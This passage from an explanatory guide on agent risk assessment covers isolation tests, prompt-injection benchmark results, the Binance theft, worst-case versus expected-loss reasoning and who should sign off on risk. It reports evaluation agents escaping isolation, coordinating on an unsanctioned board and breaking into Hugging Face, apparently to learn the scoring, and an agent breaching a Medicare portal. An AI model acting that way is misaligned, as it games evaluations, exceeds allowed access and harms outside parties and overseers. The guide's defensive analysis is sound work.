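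A team can test whether an environment is isolated before running a model in it. A tester inside the environment tries to contact an outside server that the team controls, and a colleague checks whether the request arrives. The team should repeat the test after any change to the configuration.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), a report by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

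If agents are separate, a team can examine each one alone and record the worst it could do. That record is far from complete if the agents share a message board, because each one can influence all the others. In Parisel's diagrams, 1,200 agents that all read and write to one board would have 1,438,800 arrows between them. The effective autonomy of each agent would include everything that all 1,200 are allowed to do.

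Agents that communicate can also share the weaknesses they discover. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.5% chance of finding a particular weakness, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 99.8%. Without communication, only the few agents that found the weakness could use it, but with communication, a single message could tell all the others.

Testers can look for unexpected connections between agents by leaving a harmless marker in every place one agent can write, then searching for it in everything the other agents can read. At the example company, this would reveal the notes that the invoice agent and the supplier-records agent share. The search could miss a connection through an outside website, so the team also needs to test the restrictions on outbound traffic.

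#### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI has blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea disputes this. In its *Security Incident Update* the next day, Binance initially explained that an attacker may have used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach a service container, a packaged program running on Binance's systems, and submit unauthorised withdrawals. Binance had found no evidence that the private keys to its wallets had leaked.

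Binance published a fuller report on November 3. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) give its account of the sequence:

1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned the roles of that engineer and some colleagues.
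2. In September, another engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer.
3. On October 20, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One of those computers held a token for deploying software.
4. On October 29, the attackers used the stolen credentials to deploy software of their own and trigger the theft.

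Binance's account shows that, from one engineer's computer, the AI tool could help an attacker take over two colleagues' computers, but the tool may have been able to reach more. As reported, Binance did not say which systems the tool was connected to, what permissions it held, or whether it was an agent. Nor did Binance say whether the attackers deceived a model or used the tool through the engineer's login. According to Muncaster, Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

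Binance has not published a worst-case list for the tool, so any false assumption has to be inferred. A list would have missed this theft if it assumed that a tool opened on one employee's computer could affect only that employee's work. It would also have been incomplete if it assumed that only the employee would use the tool.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that Binance's AI tool was the only new element in the attack. He says the other steps, including the use of a deployment permission that was too broad, didn't require a model. A narrower permission might have blocked the theft even after the attackers had misused the tool.

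Binance also struggled to stop the theft once it began. The first large transfers took four minutes, but the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. According to AsiaOne, suspending withdrawals did not stop every kind of transfer, and Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations.

Companies can rehearse stopping an agent by having testers start a long series of harmless tool calls, order the agent to stop, and measure the time until the last effect appears at the affected system. Clinton recommends planning shutdowns at three levels before an incident: disconnecting every service for everyone, removing access for one group of users, and blocking changes to a single service.

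### One list for attacks and accidents

Of the four incidents, only the Binance theft involved an outside attacker. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked other organisations' systems during tests, but no outsider had tricked them into it. The incident-response agent did not attack any systems, and it produced a fix that Anthropic was able to use.

One worst-case list can cover both attacks and accidents because it starts from what an agent can do, regardless of why it does it. Clinton argues that an agent that drifts from its owner's intentions is "indistinguishable from an insider attack".

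At the example company, the bank's cap would limit losses even in a case like Binance's. A thief who took over the computer of the employee who approves new bank details could approve an account number without the safeguard of a phone call to the supplier. But the weekend's losses still could not exceed €200,000, unless the thief could also change the cap from that computer.

The list has to include harms that only a thief or only a confused agent is likely to cause. A confused agent might leave a genuine invoice unpaid, which a thief has no interest in doing. A thief is more likely to pick the most profitable action and repeat it up to the limit.

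The cause matters again after an incident. Correcting a faulty setting may be enough if it was an accident, but an attacker may come back and use what they learned. Binance replaced the first engineer's computer and credentials in June, and the attackers returned to the same team in October.

### Changes that should reopen the analysis

Many companies review their risks every quarter. Clinton considers that too slow for agents, because agents can change faster than staff can record the new risks, and suggests automating part of the work. A company can also start a review whenever it makes a change that could invalidate the previous review.

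| Change | What the team reconsiders |
|---|---|
| New model | How often attackers can deceive it, and any harms the team left out because the old model seemed incapable of them |
| New or updated tool | Its worst use, its combinations with the agent's other tools, and the limits on its calls |
| New data source | Who can write to it, which decisions depend on it, and whether it opens another route to a listed harm |
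| New connected agent | What the agents could do together, and whether either can influence the other's approvals |

An agent needs another review when its model changes, even if its permissions stay the same. The team has to repeat its deception tests, but its tests of the bank's cap remain valid because the bank enforces the cap whichever model the agent uses. Clinton advises companies to plan for the abilities a model will have in six months. Anthropic normally gives a new agent to a small group first and watches the agent's activity before expanding access. A company could introduce an upgraded model in the same way.

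New connections are harder to spot because an agent may gain one without anyone formally linking it to another system. For example, an administrator might add a second agent to a chat channel, or two teams might start saving notes in the same folder.

Suppose the invoice agent's company later adds a treasury agent that can ask the bank to raise the daily cap when genuine invoices pile up. The treasury agent decides when to ask by reading the invoice agent's notes, and the bank grants its requests without consulting anyone else. The invoice agent's model, tools and data sources stay the same. But a planted note could now lead the treasury agent to request a higher cap, and the worst case for a weekend would rise from €200,000 to €3 million.

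## Decide whether the remaining worst case is acceptable

Once testers have seen the bank refuse payments over the daily cap, the company can treat €200,000 as the most a thief could take over a weekend. The company could bear a loss of €250,000, and the invoice agent saves it €150,000 a year. But the decision to run the agent also depends on how often a theft might happen and who else the agent could harm.

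### Two views of acceptable risk

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advised organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access" and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They argue that an agent's weaknesses can combine in unpredictable ways, and that the results become harder to foresee and contain as the agent gains authority. They consider current tests too immature to rely on, because a slight rewording can change the results and the tests only partly reflect real conditions. Until the tests improve, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They add that a company can sometimes reduce repetitive work by dropping a low-value process instead of using an agent.

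The invoice agent moves money and reads confidential contracts, so the company could not both follow this advice and keep the agent as it is.

Clinton, writing in July 2026, is more worried about what happens when a security team refuses to approve agents. Employees may connect agents to company systems anyway, with no logs and usually no way to switch the agents off. Clinton also warns that approving agents without controls leads to incidents. The security team should therefore understand and limit each risk, then accept it deliberately. A review should look for the conditions under which the company would approve an agent, because waiting for zero risk "means waiting forever". Anthropic takes this approach with its own software. By July 2026, an agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. It works on temporary machines without access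 to production keys, and a person reviews the code before it goes live.

Clinton gives no figures for how often refusal leads to unapproved use, and Anthropic sells agents. An employee without the invoice agent could easily paste suppliers' contracts into a personal assistant, but could not connect it to the payment account without a credential. Refusing the agent might therefore make a disclosure more likely without adding much risk of theft.

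Both sides would start with low-risk agents, expand access gradually and require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse, but they disagree about whether enforced limits can make a sensitive task acceptable. The agencies wrote partly for operators of critical infrastructure, where a failure could endanger the public, so their rule may be stricter than a company needs for a capped payment account. The case for their caution is stronger for the suppliers' contracts, which the cap does not protect.

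### How often attackers deceive current models

Whichever view the company prefers, it needs to know roughly how often an attack would succeed. Developers publish figures on this in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days apart in September.

Both include results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The benchmark grew out of public competitions like the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Contestants planted instructions meant to make agents leak data, destroy files or spend money. Gray Swan then kept about 1,800 attacks because they tended to work on several models.

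| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Did the attacker adapt? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No | 8.5% chance of at least one |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No | 1.0% chance of at least one |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | 10 | Only to an earlier model | 2.64% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing with safeguards | 10 | Only to an earlier model | 0% of attempts |
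| Claude Fable 5.1, programming | 200 | Yes, to the test scenarios | 56.87% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1, programming with safeguards | 200 | Yes, to the test scenarios | 12.80% of attempts |

The safeguards check what the agent reads for planted instructions and, in the browser, also block dangerous actions. The first two rows are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI ran the benchmark with its safeguards on and Anthropic ran it without its protections against prompt injection.

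The choice of model makes a large difference. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 27.0% on the same test, and Anthropic reports that most other developers' models scored between 24% and 53%. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

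Claude Opus 5's resistance to browser-based prompt injection seems to depend on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September tests, attacks succeeded in seven of 110 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with them.

These figures also cover only instruction injection. The forged data that Choi and colleagues tested still deceived GPT-5.2 about half the time. The invoice agent's company is most likely to face a forged confirmation of new bank details, so the system cards may be of little use in judging its main risk.

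### Why fixed tests understate the risk

A developer can train a model to resist a known set of attacks, but a real attacker can look for one that still works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers to adapt their attacks to each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

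Claude Fable 5.1's programming results show a similar gap. On the fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success in programming scenarios. The last two rows of the table come from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on. More than half of its attempts succeeded without safeguards, and it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

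The fixed benchmark also failed to reveal that the weak point was an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software may pass a request to this model when the request looks related to cybersecurity. On the benchmark, the older model seemed as safe as Fable 5.1, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs. Against the trained attacker, every successful attack came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Those requests may have been easier to handle, since the software had already diverted the suspicious ones. A company that chooses an agent for its model should therefore check whether another model will answer some of its requests.

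Adding to a fixed test can change its result. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts. In September, when Anthropic's report covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the same model scored 4.8%, although Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test.

Tests with the trained attacker probably overstate the danger to an ordinary company. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the details of their target, and that each extra attempt increases their chance of being noticed. The thief who writes to the invoice agent cannot see its instructions or notes, but could rent the same model, imitate the company's mailbox and practise there without alerting anyone.

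### The case against worst-case thinking

The method described so far starts from the worst an agent could do. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who co-wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*, criticised this kind of reasoning in a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking*. He argued that people who reason this way consider only half of a decision, because they focus on extreme outcomes and ignore their probability and the benefits of going ahead. They also require anyone proposing an action to prove that disaster is impossible, which nobody can do.

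Schneier added that worst-case thinking can support either side of an argument, because doing nothing has a worst case too. His example was the volcanic ash that closed European airspace that spring. If planes flew, one might crash, but if they stayed on the ground, organs for transplant might not arrive in time. Clinton's warning about unapproved agents is a similar argument. If the company refuses the invoice agent, it gives up €150,000 a year and may find an employee using something worse.

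This is a sound objection to rejecting an agent for its worst case alone. But the worst case deserves more weight when someone is trying to cause it, because a thief can plan to start on a Friday evening, when an accident would start only by chance.

Average losses can also mislead when a single loss would be ruinous. Before the company introduced the cap and the human approver, a thief could have taken the whole €3 million. If thieves had made 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.01% chance of success, the average loss would have been €30,000 a year, well below the €150,000 saving. But the company would have had about a 1% chance each year, and nearly 10% over ten years, of losing twelve times what it can bear. A loss that large might have put it out of business, which would also have ended the savings.

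The company first needs to rule out any loss that would end it or that nobody could reverse, because a low probability doesn't make such a loss acceptable. Schneier's objection applies to losses the company could survive, and there it should weigh the likely loss against the benefit.

### The invoice agent's figures

The €200,000 worst case is below the €250,000 the company can bear, so the agent passes the test of survival. Next, the company estimates how much it would lose in an average year. If *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that each one gets past both the agent and the employee who approves new bank details, and *L* the largest loss from one theft, then

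chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

expected loss = n × p × L.

The company assumes 100 attempts a year and tries two values for *p*.

| | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft | 63% | 9.5% |
| Chance of two or more thefts | 26% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss, at most | €200,000 | €20,000 |
| Annual saving minus that loss | −€50,000 | €130,000 |

The agent fails at 1%, because it could cost more than it saves, but passes comfortably at 0.1%. It breaks even at 0.75%, or three successful thefts every four years. These loss estimates are upper limits, since a thief who succeeded on a weeknight could take at most €100,000. Some of the loss may not be new, because thieves could also have deceived the clerks who did the work before.

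The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If attackers made 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the company would be back to a 63% chance of theft and an expected loss of up to €200,000.

At 1%, the company also has about a one-in-four chance of suffering two or more thefts in a year. Two weekend thefts would cost €400,000, which is more than it can bear. It could prevent the second by stopping the agent after the first, if someone noticed in time. But the agent still wouldn't be worth running, because stopping it would also end the savings. With 100 attempts spread evenly over the year, the agent saves €1,500 between attempts, while each attempt costs up to €2,000 on average.

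#### The assumption of independence

Both formulas treat *p* as the same for every attempt, and the first also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. VentureBeat reports test results that suggest otherwise. When Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was tested on tasks that involved operating a computer screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

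Fable 5.1's browser results show the same pattern. Its 29 failures without safeguards came from 10 of the 110 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one. The model seems to fail repeatedly in some situations rather than occasionally in all of them.

That could help the company. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that thieves have a method that works on 10% of attempts, and that without it no attempt works. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one theft in a year falls from 63% to about 10%. If the company stopped the agent after the first theft, its expected loss would be at most about €20,000. If it kept the agent running and the thieves had the method, it could expect about ten thefts that year.

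Assuming that the agent and the approver fail independently is more dangerous, because the same false story may deceive both. If an attack has a 10% chance of deceiving each of them, multiplying the two gives a combined rate of 1%. But if the employee approved half of the fraudulent changes that got past the agent, the combined rate would be 5%. Thieves can also learn from failed attempts, so the rate may rise during the year.

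#### Choosing a rate

The published figures vary too widely to settle whether the remaining worst case is acceptable. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the most informative screen still approved 24% of harmful requests. Multiplying that by Fable 5.1's 0.1% failure rate for a single attempt on the fixed benchmark gives a combined rate of about 0.02%. Using the 12.80% rate from the trained attacker instead gives about 3%, and using Choi and colleagues' result for forged data gives about 12%. The break-even rate of 0.75% is well within that range. An employee who phones the supplier should also do much better than a volunteer reading a screen, so the true rate may depend mostly on how often the employee skips the call.

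The company can make the decision less sensitive to this uncertainty by lowering the cap. With a cap of €25,000 a day, the worst weekend and an average year at a 1% success rate would each cost €100,000. That is less than the €150,000 saving, but the saving would shrink because staff would have to pay more invoices themselves.

### Harm to people outside the company

The €250,000 limit describes what the company can bear. It cannot justify a loss that falls on someone else.

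In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

Those two judgments are compatible. OpenAI had decided to run the agent, while the Australian government had no say in the risk and no chance to investigate for about three months. Assessing only the damage would have missed both complaints.

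A company that wants to run agents without the consent of everyone they put at risk should expect duties similar to those of drivers, starting with telling people promptly when an agent has harmed them. The company could argue that nearly every useful activity puts other people at some risk, and that nobody can ask all of them for permission. Drivers, for example, do not need the consent of every pedestrian, but they do have to follow public rules, carry insurance and report serious accidents.

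The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise owners to use only software components whose risks they fully understand and accept, including any effects outside their own systems. For the invoice agent, the main outside effect is still the email that could disclose every supplier's prices, terms and bank details. The suppliers would suffer much of that harm but receive none of the €150,000.

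The company can reduce the possible disclosure by enforcing limits on the agent's tools and email. While the agent handles an invoice, its tools could open only that supplier's contract, database entry and notes, and it could send email only to that supplier's address on file. The agent would also have to start each supplier's work with an empty context. A thief who controlled a supplier's mailbox could then obtain only that supplier's information. The agent would become less useful for work that compares suppliers, such as spotting the same invoice submitted under two names.

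### Who should accept the risk

Clinton says people with the authority to accept a risk should do so explicitly, and recommends keeping a current risk register backed by a group of executives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want written policies that define who owns an agent's risks and who is legally accountable for them.

Clinton finds accountability clearest when an agent has its own narrow account for one job, or when an employee directs it and answers for the result. Accountability becomes unclear when an agent uses a person's authority in systems the person is not watching. The invoice agent has the company's credential and works at night, so the company needs to name an owner before anything goes wrong.

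Whoever built the agent should not be the only person to sign, because that person gets credit for the savings while the losses fall on someone else's budget. The company might divide the decisions like this:

| Remaining harm | Who bears it | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes up to €200,000 in a weekend | The company | The finance director | Accept if there is good reason to expect a success rate below 0.75% |
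| The agent overpays genuine suppliers by up to €200,000 | Mostly the company | The finance director | Accept, since most of the money should come back |
| False invoices use up the daily cap | Suppliers whose payments are late | The finance director | Accept if staff can pay urgent invoices themselves |
| The agent discloses every supplier's contract and bank details | The suppliers and the company | The executive responsible for suppliers' data | Refuse until the two limits on disclosure are in place |

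The board would have to decide whether to accept a loss above €250,000, because it could threaten the whole company. The signed record should include the assumptions behind each decision, such as the 100 attempts a year and the phone call to the supplier. It should also expire when the company changes the agent's model, tools, data sources or connections.

The company should not deploy the agent if any of these is true:

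- A single failure could cost more than the company can survive, and no independent limit prevents it.
- The agent could do serious, irreversible harm to people who have not agreed to the risk.
- The decision depends on a limit that nobody has tested.
- The expected loss is greater than the benefit, even after the company has tightened the limits.
- Nobody with the necessary authority is willing to sign.

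Ordinary software may also handle enough of the task. It can compare an invoice's amount with an approved order, and instructions in an email cannot make it accept a different price.

A company that rejects one version of an agent may still accept a more limited one. The invoice agent could read the mail and prepare payments overnight, without permission to submit them, and staff could check and send the payments each morning. The company would save less than €150,000 a year, but a thief could no longer receive any money while the office was empty.
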